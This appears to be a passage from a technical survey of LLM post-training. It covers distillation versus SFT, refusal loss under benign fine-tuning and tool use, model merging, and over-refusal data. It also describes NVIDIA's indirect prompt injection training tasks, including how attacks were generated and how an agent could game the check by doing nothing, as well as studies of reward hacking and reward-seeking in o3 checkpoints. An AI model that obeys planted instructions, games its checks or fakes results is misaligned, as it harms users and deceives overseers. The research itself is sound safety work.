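MOPD took about 15 to 23 times as much computing time as SFT for nearly identical results, not counting the one-time generation of the specialists' answers for SFT. Merging recovered an average of 99.0% of the gains in the largest model and 87.3% in the smallest. Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons. In the one from *Open-MOPD*, better SFT reduced the advantage of on-policy distillation from 5.5 points to 0.5.

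One clear benefit of on-policy distillation was that it disturbed the student's other abilities less than SFT did. The difference was modest when the teachers were the same size as the student. But when 8-billion-weight specialists for the three agent tasks taught a 1.7-billion-weight student, SFT lowered scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points and MOPD by 3.3. SFT, however, recovered 99.3% of the intended skill, compared with 73.3% for MOPD.

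Other results are less favourable to SFT. Chang and colleagues' merged student scored 68.6 when trained on fixed answers from the teachers and 69.8 when trained on answers it wrote itself. At Kuaishou, where large-scale SFT had moved the specialists far from the student, Liang and colleagues found that SFT on correct specialist answers recovered 10.7% of the gains. Plain MOPD did better but still recovered only 30.0%.

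Liang and colleagues raised this to 97.0% with several changes. They started from a merge, chose prompts that the specialist could answer and the student could not, weighted the specialists equally in the loss, and used a frozen copy of the merge as an extra teacher to limit drift. A short final round focused on skills that still lagged. Having the student write its own answers was evidently not enough on its own. For specialists that reinforcement learning has changed only slightly, tuned SFT or a merge is a sensible first attempt and may make more expensive methods unnecessary.

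### Scoring one token or the whole vocabulary

Developers also disagree about how many of the teacher's probabilities to use at each position. Suppose again that the teacher gives "large", "big" and "huge" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Scoring only the word the student writes gives a signal of +0.56 for "large" or −0.69 for "big" or "huge", so each update depends on chance. Scoring the whole vocabulary uses all three probabilities every time and gives a reverse KL of 0.19.

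*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) argues that the sampled-token method makes the updates noisy and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek scores the whole vocabulary, which takes substantial engineering. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the teacher's probabilities for one 10,000-token answer would take 2 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them.

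In preliminary experiments, NVIDIA tried scoring either the most likely tokens or the whole vocabulary. Neither improved its results, and both did worse on some agent benchmarks. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text the teacher would rarely generate, and that matching all of them adds to the noise. It doesn't consider these experiments proof that the approach can't work.

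Ma and colleagues compared distillation using only the sampled token with distillation using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The student achieved 94% of the specialists' gains with the sampled token and 91% with the 64 tokens. Most of that gap came from a 1.4-point difference in instruction following. When the unrelated Qwen3-235B-A22B was the mathematics teacher, the 64-token method reduced the student's score on the 2026 AIME contest to 0.4%.

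Chang and colleagues found the opposite with their merged student. Using the same software for each method, they reached 68.1 with the sampled token, 69.4 with the whole vocabulary and 69.6 with the student's 16 most likely tokens. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) also reports better overall results from scoring several tokens, in a document-reading model with 0.8 billion weights.

NVIDIA's explanation accounts for much of this. Wider scoring passes on more of what the teacher has learned, which helps when the teacher is reliable on the student's text and does more damage when it isn't. This doesn't explain why Ma and colleagues saw no benefit with closely related teachers. Chang and colleagues trained for only 50 updates, and a less noisy signal may matter more in such a short run. Their results also suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit by scoring a handful of tokens, without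 DeepSeek's infrastructure.

### Which models use it

DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have the largest published sets of teachers, with more than ten each. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in its previous recipe with distillation. Xiaomi lists six domains for MiMo-V2-Flash: search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also names GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as users of the method, but does not report how many teachers they had.

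Other projects use fewer teachers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four, as does *IQuest-Q1* (2026), whose teachers each cover a different kind of agent work. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the method to existing post-trained models, with three or four teachers depending on the version. According to Xie and colleagues, MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead learned from their specialists through SFT.

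A distillation stage in a recipe may also have done very little. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that Metis-1.6 was distilled from four specialists in a single update, at a tenth of the intended learning rate. That moved the weights about a hundredth as far as a normal run would have. The model solved one more of 30 AIME problems with extended reasoning off, and gained 2.3 points on an instruction-following test with it on. It did not match the best scores of its reasoning and agent specialists. Its developers now plan 40 to 80 updates at the full learning rate.

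## How safety tuning, tool-use training and merging affect one another

Safety tuning, tool-use training and merging all change the same weights, so any one of them can undo the effects of another. A model that refused harmful requests after safety tuning may carry some of them out once it has learned to use a browser. Merging it with other models by averaging their weights may make it safer or less safe.

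### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model could weaken its refusals even when the training data was harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They used SFT on five harmless datasets to make 138 tuned versions of eight chat models, then sent each version 288 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

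When the researchers trained small adapters for seven of the models, datasets of varied instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions, while maths and medical questions did so in only 3 of 42. Updating all the weights of two models weakened refusals more. The original models complied with 0.7% and 3.1% of harmful requests, and their tuned versions complied with 41% to 84%. Repeated runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points, so chance also affected the results.

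Other studies found more harm from maths data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after tuning on GSM8K, though less than after tuning on harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning on the same dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful responses from 11.3% to 28.3%. In Cao and colleagues' tests, that model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after maths training. The two tests evidently measure different things, because the untuned model scored 11.3% on one and 0.7% on the other. These results mean a developer can't assume that a narrow, harmless dataset will leave refusals intact.

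### What changes inside the model

One explanation for the loss of safety is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. If the simplest version of it were right, a tuned model would no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

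Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer begins.

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well in all 138 tuned versions as in the originals, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation between the two kinds of request shrank. The median version kept 38% of the original separation where refusals had weakened and 87% where they had not. Versions whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation.

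So the tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but that difference led to a refusal less often. This agrees with the earlier finding that safety tuning acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. SFT on ordinary instructions trains a model to begin every answer helpfully, and a refusal would have to start in those same tokens.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, and the study does not establish that the change before the answer causes the extra compliance. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

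### Refusals in agents

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may refuse them less reliably when it uses tools, even with no further training. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, comparing their refusals with and without tools. With tools, proprietary models failed to refuse 26.3% of harmful requests, up from 22.1%, and open models failed to refuse 47.7%, up from 40.7%.

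The result also depends on when the harmful request arrives. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models the same 400 harmful tasks at different points in a session. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful task came first and in 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks. The other six models became safer by 9 to 38 percentage points. Most safety tests for agents put the harmful task first, so they may be testing models when they are least safe.

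Isolating the effect of training requires testing a model in the same setting before and after. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this for SFT on harmless web-browsing records in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
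| GLM-4 9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more, although Hahm and colleagues describe the general effect as a reduced tendency to refuse. Much of the increase in harmful tasks completed by those two models probably came from their improved ability to use a browser. They could barely operate one before training, so they would have failed many harmful tasks even without refusing.

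Training on coding tasks had more consistent effects. All five models tested refused fewer harmful tasks and completed more of them. The refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2% in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 40.1% to 37.0% in GPT-4o mini.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's tool use less safe without much change in how often it refuses requests. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training models to search left their ordinary refusal rates about the same but made their search queries much less safe under a stress test. The models were rewarded for correct answers, which favours queries that closely match the user's request. Before this training, they had often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences, but the reward did not encourage them to keep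 doing this.

The researchers reversed this during the same training. They identified a direction in the model's internal state associated with harmful queries, and lowered the reward when a query moved the state in that direction. Query safety returned to its original level within 200 steps, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions and 0.3% more computation.

A safety test without tools can miss such changes. When Farn and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on examples of function calls, its rate of harmful responses on a chat test rose only from 1.2% to 3.5%, compared with 38.9% after tuning on conversations between doctors and patients. But the test gave the model no tools, so it could not measure whether tuning on function calls made the model more likely to misuse them.

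### Two kinds of refusal, in two orders

Some developers also train a model to decline questions it can't answer reliably, such as those about a person who doesn't exist. These knowledge refusals have a different purpose from safety refusals, but the two look alike, and training for one affects the other.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach both kinds of refusal to Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers trained on the two datasets one after the other, in both orders, and also mixed together in a single run. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three models.

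| Training | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (maths) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 58.6 | 30.3 | 48.2 |
| Knowledge refusal only | 67.2 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 61.0 |
| Safety only | 60.5 | 57.4 | 63.3 | 37.5 |
| Knowledge refusal, then safety | 67.3 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 21.9 |
| Safety, then knowledge refusal | 56.1 | 47.0 | 93.9 | 74.9 |
| Both mixed in one run | 60.7 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |

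Training on knowledge refusal first kept general ability intact and reduced over-refusal. The reverse order lowered both ability scores by more than 11 points and left the models refusing three quarters of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These models also refused harmful requests most often, but a model that refuses nearly everything would do the same.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety tuning broadly suppresses answers if it comes before knowledge-refusal training has made refusals more selective. A simpler explanation is that the last stage has the most influence. Knowledge-refusal training raised over-refusal and lowered the maths score, both on its own and after safety tuning. When safety tuning came last, its harmless examples could correct the over-refusal. But this doesn't explain the MMLU scores, which safety tuning lowered by seven points on its own and hardly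 at all after knowledge-refusal training.

The untuned Llama model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, which came from a collection called AdvBench, yet Farn and colleagues found no harmful responses from the same model on a test also called AdvBench. The differences between rows are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute levels. The experiment shows that order can matter a great deal for two particular datasets, but it does not establish that safety tuning should always come last.

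### Does safety tuning cost other skills?

Researchers sometimes call a loss of ability caused by safety tuning a "safety tax". In Son and colleagues' experiment, safety tuning alone lowered MMLU scores in all three models, by 1.5 points for Qwen, 5.5 for Llama and 14.5 for Gemma. On GSM8K, a maths benchmark, Llama's score fell by 15 points, but Qwen's rose by 8 and Gemma's by 3.

Safety tuning may also impair tool use. Sun and colleagues report that safety SFT reduced a small model's score on a multi-turn tool-calling test from 64% to 17%. However, a result for one small model is weak evidence about safety tuning in general.

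A model can score lower without losing a skill, because tests mark refused questions as wrong. One model in Xue and colleagues' study refused nearly every grade-school maths problem, so its score would not have shown whether it could still solve them. Son and colleagues report only accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, so it is unclear how much of the loss was over-refusal. The distinction matters because better harmless examples can reduce over-refusal, while a lost skill may require more training on that skill.

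Djuhera and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the training data for another task barely reduced performance. Across four models and two tasks, the safety examples changed task accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 points and MMLU scores by no more than 0.3. Average harmfulness on one test fell from 23.2% to 12.0%. Bianchi and colleagues had found similarly small losses in 2023.

The contrast suggests that the tax depends on what else the model trains on. Most of the data in the two studies that found little tax had nothing to do with refusals, whereas even the mixed data in Son and colleagues' runs came from two datasets about refusing. But none of these experiments varied the other training data while holding everything else fixed. The models also answered without lengthy reasoning, so the results are poor evidence about the tax on a model trained to reason at length.

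### Merging can restore safety or damage it

Merging can repair a model whose refusals have weakened, without any safety data. Farn and colleagues merged each tuned model with the safer model it came from, much as Cohere did to recover skill with long documents. Tuning on medical conversations had raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful responses from 1.2% to 38.9%. Merging lowered it to 4.1% and slightly raised the model's medical score.

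Merging often restored only part of the lost safety. Training on reasoning had raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful responses from 9.1% to 17.9%, and merging lowered it to 12.3%. For the Llama model tuned on function calls, merging lowered the rate from 3.5% to 2.4%. Farn and colleagues chose the strength of the merge by performance on the new task, so considering safety as well might have recovered more. They acknowledge that any unsafe behaviour in the earlier model can survive the merge.

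SafeMERGE blends only the layers that seem to have lost safety. It uses two adapters for the same model, one trained on the new task and one on safety examples. For each layer:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the safety-tuned model. The difference, V, serves as a record of what safety tuning changed.
2. Project the task adapter's change, Δ, onto V.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between Δ and its projection. A low value means that the task moved the layer in a direction unlike that of safety tuning.
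4. If the similarity is below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the change with a blend:

new change = α × task change + (1 − α) × safety change

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a layer's similarity is 0.5. If the task adapter changed a weight in that layer by +0.4 and the safety adapter changed it by −0.1, then with α at 0.7 the merged change is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.25. In a layer with a similarity of 0.8, the weight would keep the full +0.4.

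Djuhera and colleagues compared this with other repairs on four models, each tuned separately on maths and on biomedical questions. The table averages their eight comparisons, and its last column gives the share of harmful responses on the DirectHarm test.

| Model | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.7% | 12.2% |
| After tuning | 70.3% | 23.2% |
| Tuned with safety examples in the data | 70.3% | 12.0% |
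| Tuned, then minus the task vector of an unsafe model | 62.4% | 13.4% |
| Tuned, then SafeMERGE | 71.0% | 8.9% |

SafeMERGE kept all the gain in accuracy and left the models safer than they were before tuning. The safety improvement can't be attributed to merging alone, because the safety adapter added new safety tuning. The comparison also didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could have come from greater caution with harmless requests. Subtracting an unsafe model's task vector reduced harm about as well as adding safety examples, but it removed most of what the model had learned about the new task.

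The same arithmetic can make a model less safe. If one model in a merge no longer refuses harmful requests, its task vector contains that change, and the merge adds it along with everything else. Hammoud and colleagues warned of this in a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Anyone who merges public models faces this risk. Several of the tuned versions that Hitit and colleagues collected from the internet came from people who had deliberately removed refusals.

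### Mixing data or merging models

A developer who wants a helpful, honest and harmless model can train one model on all the relevant data or train several and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using DPO in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups, trained a separate model on each group, and merged the five. They also trained single models on mixtures of the same data, chosen in three ways.

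The table shows the average relative improvement over the starting model in the three qualities.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Plain weight averaging | +7.4% | +0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| The researchers' own merge | +15.0% | +3.4% |

The researchers conclude that merging models is better than mixing data, but this depends on the merging method. The best data mixture beat plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES on both models. The researchers' own method separates each layer's changes into directions, gives more weight to models with unusually large changes, and varies the number of directions it keeps by layer.

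The harmlessness score averages a safety test with a test of whether the model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On Llama, the paper's merge raised the second score from 27.0% to 69.3%, while the safety score fell from 91.2% to 89.9%. The whole gain in "harmlessness" therefore came from less over-refusal, which is valuable but is not better protection against harmful requests. On Mistral, both scores improved.

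In the separate models, honesty training also affected safety. It raised Mistral's safety score from 78.1% to 84.0% but lowered its score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 74.7% to 60.8%. Llama's scores changed in the same directions, but by less. Son and colleagues likewise found that teaching models to admit ignorance made them refuse more of both kinds of request, so training unrelated to safety can cause over-refusal.

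### Nemotron 3 Ultra's agentic safety teacher

A single task can also involve both safety and tool use. An agent reads emails, web pages and records written by other people, and any of these may contain text meant to redirect it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The user's request is harmless, so the agent should carry it out rather than refuse it, and ignore the planted instruction.

NVIDIA trained a specialist for this, one of the teachers it distilled into its main model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, each training task works as follows:

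1. A user in a business setting makes a harmless request that requires a tool for reading information.
2. The tool returns ordinary text, such as a support ticket, a CV or notes on a patient, with an instruction planted in it.
3. The planted instruction asks for a call to a different tool, which can change something sensitive.
4. A program inspects the record of tool calls. The agent passes if it never called the forbidden tool with the arguments the attacker wanted.

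The attacks cover unauthorised actions, altered data, denial of service and data theft. NVIDIA made them difficult by having one model rewrite each planted instruction until a smaller model obeyed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded.

Safety training rarely has an automatic check, but here the harm is a specific tool call, so a program can check whether that call appears in the record. The check takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same record. A persuasive explanation can sway a model judge, but it can't change the result of this check.

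But it checks only that one call. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a support ticket that contains an instruction to change the customer's email address to an attacker's.

| What the agent does | Result of the check | Good outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the ticket and changes nothing | Pass | Yes |
| Changes the address to the attacker's | Fail | No |
| Stops without writing a summary | Pass | No |
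| Deletes the customer's account | Pass | No |
| Advises the user to make the change | Pass | No |

NVIDIA says the training also teaches the model to finish the user's task, but the check it describes covers only the planted call. Without a separate reward for finishing the task, an agent could pass the check by doing nothing.

The tasks allow a subtler shortcut. The user's request never requires the forbidden tool, so an agent could pass every time by avoiding sensitive tools after reading anything. That agent would fail a user who asked it to make the changes listed in a ticket. Developers could guard against this with matched tasks in which the user sometimes wants the same call, much as harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones guard against over-refusal in chat.

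The attacks may also be too easy for the model that learns from them. NVIDIA selected them by how well they worked against Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model than Ultra, and Ultra learns little from attacks it already resists. The check is also not run directly on the main model, so a shortcut that the teacher had learned could pass to the student unnoticed.

Resisting planted instructions also differs from refusing a user's harmful request. The agents that Hahm and colleagues tested failed when the harmful task came from the user, and these training tasks contain no such requests. A developer who wants both protections has to train and test for each.

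## Why a post-trained model is not necessarily an SFT-only model

Many of the experiments on refusals, tool use and merging changed a model with SFT alone, because SFT is cheap and easy to repeat. It is tempting to read their results as findings about post-trained models in general. That reading treats "post-trained" and "SFT-only" as the same description, and a short argument shows that they differ:

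1. An SFT-only model has had SFT and no other post-training. SFT is itself post-training, so every SFT-only model is post-trained.
2. SFT is one post-training method among several. The others include preference learning, RLVR, distillation and merging.
3. Developers have used those other methods on real models, either after SFT or without it.
4. Some post-trained models are therefore not SFT-only, so calling a model post-trained does not imply that it had only SFT.

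One real model post-trained with a method other than SFT is enough to show that "post-trained" and "SFT-only" describe different sets of models. The existence of other methods would not show this by itself, because if every developer had used only SFT, both terms would fit the same models.

According to Lambert's textbook, modern models trained with RLHF always have some SFT as well, so it is a mistake to assume that a model trained with reinforcement learning had none. A current assistant has probably had both SFT and other post-training.

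### Test cases

| Model | What changed its weights after pre-training | Post-trained? | SFT-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | SFT on 1,000 examples | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3, SFT release | SFT | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3, DPO release | SFT, DPO | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3, final release | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| A small base model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers | SFT | Yes | Yes |
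| A merge of two SFT-only models | SFT, merging | Yes | Strictly, no |

LIMA is the standard example of an SFT-only model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it in 2023 on 1,000 varied, high-quality instruction-response pairs, and Jiang and colleagues report that its alignment was comparable to that of much larger models.

Tülu 3's developers released the weights from each of its three stages, so the name "Tülu 3" can refer to any of three models. According to Lambert, the preference stage made the model much chattier and raised its scores on chat leaderboards. The RLVR stage then improved its mathematics, raising the 8-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score by 3.3 points. The SFT release has neither change, so a test of it alone doesn't show how the later models perform, even if the result is reported as being about "Tülu 3".

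Post-training does not require SFT. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1's first SFT data was a heavily filtered selection of R1-Zero's reasoning, so that SFT stage taught R1 behavior that R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning.

When a developer trains a small base model on R1's answers, the student is SFT-only, because the term describes how its own weights changed. If the student writes long reasoning and corrects itself along the way, that is weak evidence about SFT in general, because SFT on short answers written by a person would have led to different behavior.

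A model whose most recent training was SFT may have had other kinds of post-training earlier. The largest OpenThoughts-Agent model was made by applying SFT on recorded trajectories to Qwen3-32B. Lambert counts Qwen3-32B among the models whose developers followed a recipe like DeepSeek-R1's, so Qwen3-32B had already been through reinforcement learning.

A merge of two SFT-only models is the least clear case. Every gradient step was SFT, but merging tuned models also counts as post-training under the working definition, and it produces weights that neither SFT run reached. Calling the result "a merge of two SFT-only models" instead of "an SFT-only model" avoids the problem.

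### Nemotron 3 Ultra, stage by stage

These cases separate the two terms without showing how much the difference matters in practice. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives a better idea, because NVIDIA tested the same model at four points in its post-training:

1. SFT, in two stages. The data included 3.7 million samples of ordinary mathematics, 3.5 million of competitive programming, about 370,000 terminal conversations and about 135,000 safety examples.
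2. One stage of RLVR on many kinds of task, among them tool use, search, mathematics, safety and chat, with 16 attempts per prompt.
3. A light warm-up with more SFT, followed by a first round of MOPD.
4. A second round of MOPD, with some new teachers that NVIDIA trained from the result of the first.

A final stage trained only a component that speeds up generation and left the main weights alone.

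Safety tuning and tool-use training were thus under way in the SFT stage. NVIDIA translated about 45,000 English safety examples into six languages. It checked the translations by translating them back into English, and discarded the 10–15% whose meaning had changed too much.

NVIDIA's pre-training data already contained SFT-style text on code, science and general subjects. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, calls mid-training and SFT "almost indistinguishable in some ways", since both introduce a model to patterns of reasoning.

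| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLVR | After MOPD, round 1 | After MOPD, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| OmniScience (non-hallucination) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
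| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| HLE, no tools (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench, no tools (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 |

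The median gain after the SFT stage was 19.4 points, but gains varied widely. Contest programming and mathematics each gained 3.5 points, and RLVR changed the mathematics score by no more than one point, which NVIDIA treats as noise. Telecom support gained 37.2 points, nearly three quarters of them from RLVR. Office work gained 23.5 points, about three quarters of which came with the first round of distillation and its warm-up.

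The non-hallucination score measures how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, so a score of 4.8 means the SFT checkpoint nearly always guessed. The score means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would get 100.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns a. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so it does better to abstain whenever p is below a. If a is 0, guessing never lowers the expected reward, however unsure the model is. If a is 0.4, a model with a 30% chance of being right should abstain.

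NVIDIA rewarded abstention when it trained the teacher for instruction following and factuality, and adjusted those rewards during training to balance accuracy against hallucination. This accounts for part of the later rise. But RLVR had already brought the score to 46.3, and NVIDIA does not list abstention among that stage's tasks, so the cause of the earlier rise is less clear.

### What an SFT-only study of this model would have missed

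The SFT checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra almost never abstains from questions it can't answer, completes little more than half of telecom support tasks and fails six out of seven web research questions. None of this is true of the final model. The checkpoint's results in contest programming and mathematics are close to the final model's, but a researcher couldn't tell from the SFT scores alone which results would still hold after further training.

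The study would also have tested resistance to planted instructions too early, because the teacher that specialised in ignoring them contributed only during distillation. NVIDIA's comparison of stages includes no safety benchmark, so it does not show whether refusals grew stronger or weaker after SFT.

SFT still contributed to the gains after the SFT stage. The warm-up before distillation was SFT. NVIDIA also used SFT to train its search teacher, on trajectories that showed how to discard old search results when the context fills up. Part of the later gain on BrowseComp therefore came indirectly from SFT, through that teacher. The reasoning teacher scored 32.1 on expert questions, well above the final model, after another 40 billion tokens of SFT and some reinforcement learning.

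NVIDIA also built the SFT checkpoint as a starting point for later stages, not as the best model SFT could produce, so an SFT-only model might score higher.

A cleaner comparison trains copies of the same checkpoint in different ways. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) takes checkpoints from various points in pre-training and makes three versions of each. One gets reinforcement learning, one gets SFT on correct solutions, and one gets SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. Each run continues until it stops improving. Comparing the versions shows what reinforcement learning adds to SFT and whether it can work without SFT. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning or only with SFT could still differ because of their training text as well as their objectives, since the first learns from its own attempts and the second from supplied solutions.

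Testing the SFT checkpoint may not show the full effect of the SFT data. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), choosing more varied examples for SFT made the model generalise better after reinforcement learning. This is possibly because varied examples leave more problems on which some of the model's attempts pass and others fail, and GRPO learns only from those problems. The evidence for this explanation is so far limited to one model and 64 mathematics prompts.

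### Is reinforcement learning only reweighted SFT?

Someone could accept all these scores and still object that reinforcement learning is SFT under another name, with different weights on the examples. The mathematics behind the objection is sound. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update for an example response y* can take the form of a reinforcement learning update:

gradient of log π(y* | x) = average, over responses y that the model writes, of R(y) × gradient of log π(y | x)

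where R(y) = 1 / π(y* | x) if y is exactly y*, and 0 otherwise

If the model gives the example response a probability of 0.04, it would write that response 4% of the time and receive a reward of 25 each time, so its average reward would be 0.04 × 25 = 1. At a probability of 0.001, the reward would be 1,000. SFT therefore behaves like reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, which is given only for one exact response and is larger the less likely the model was to write it.

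Several methods try to improve SFT by correcting this. DFT multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model already gives that token, which changes the push on the correct token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.5, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but for one with a probability of 0.02, it falls from 0.98 to about 0.02. This keeps tokens the model finds unlikely from dominating the update, but it could also slow the learning of really new material, which is bound to contain such tokens.

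Another method, iw-SFT, builds on the observation that SFT on selected successful responses maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Let u be a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was collected. Each success counts in proportion to u in the reinforcement learning objective and to 1 + log u in the bound, which is never larger. The two are equal when u is 1, but they are 2 and 1.69 when u is 2, and 10 and 3.30 when u is 10. The bound therefore becomes looser as the model moves away from the data, and iw-SFT reweights the examples to tighten it.

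The usual reply is that reweighting good examples leaves out the bad ones. Lambert accepts that the SFT and reinforcement learning updates share their main term, and calls SFT the "all-positive" special case. But reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of attempts that scored below average. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem pass, as in the earlier example, SFT on the successes uses only those 4, while GRPO uses all 16.

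There is good evidence that a model's wrong answers are useful in training. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning. SFT has no equivalent training signal. The boundary between SFT and other methods is not perfectly sharp, since the survey also covers NFT, a supervised method that learns from a model's incorrect answers. But NFT does more than reproduce example responses, so it isn't SFT in the ordinary sense.

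Even if SFT were reinforcement learning with one particular reward, as the objection claims, it would not follow that a post-trained model is an SFT-only model. A model trained with some other reward would have had training other than SFT.

The objection does have practical force regarding how good a model can get. Lambert considers SFT the foundation and says that reinforcement learning then teaches the model much more, on harder problems and in the harnesses where people will use it. Lambert thinks both are necessary at present, but also that "great models can be made with mostly SFT" and that good work on data goes a long way. The OpenThoughts-Agent results support this, since SFT on trajectories almost doubled a model's average score. A developer who wants a capable agent on a small budget may reasonably stop at SFT. Capability is only part of the question for safety research, because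 two equally capable models may have learned different things about what earns a reward.

### Reward-seeking in o3's training checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a difference. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

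Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning the reward in an unintended way. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing program that steered a boat in circles because that scored points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model that considers faking its test results and decides against it because a grader would notice is seeking reward, although it behaves as intended.

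That second example shows why reward-seeking is hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse.
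2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may treat the statement as a test and do what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

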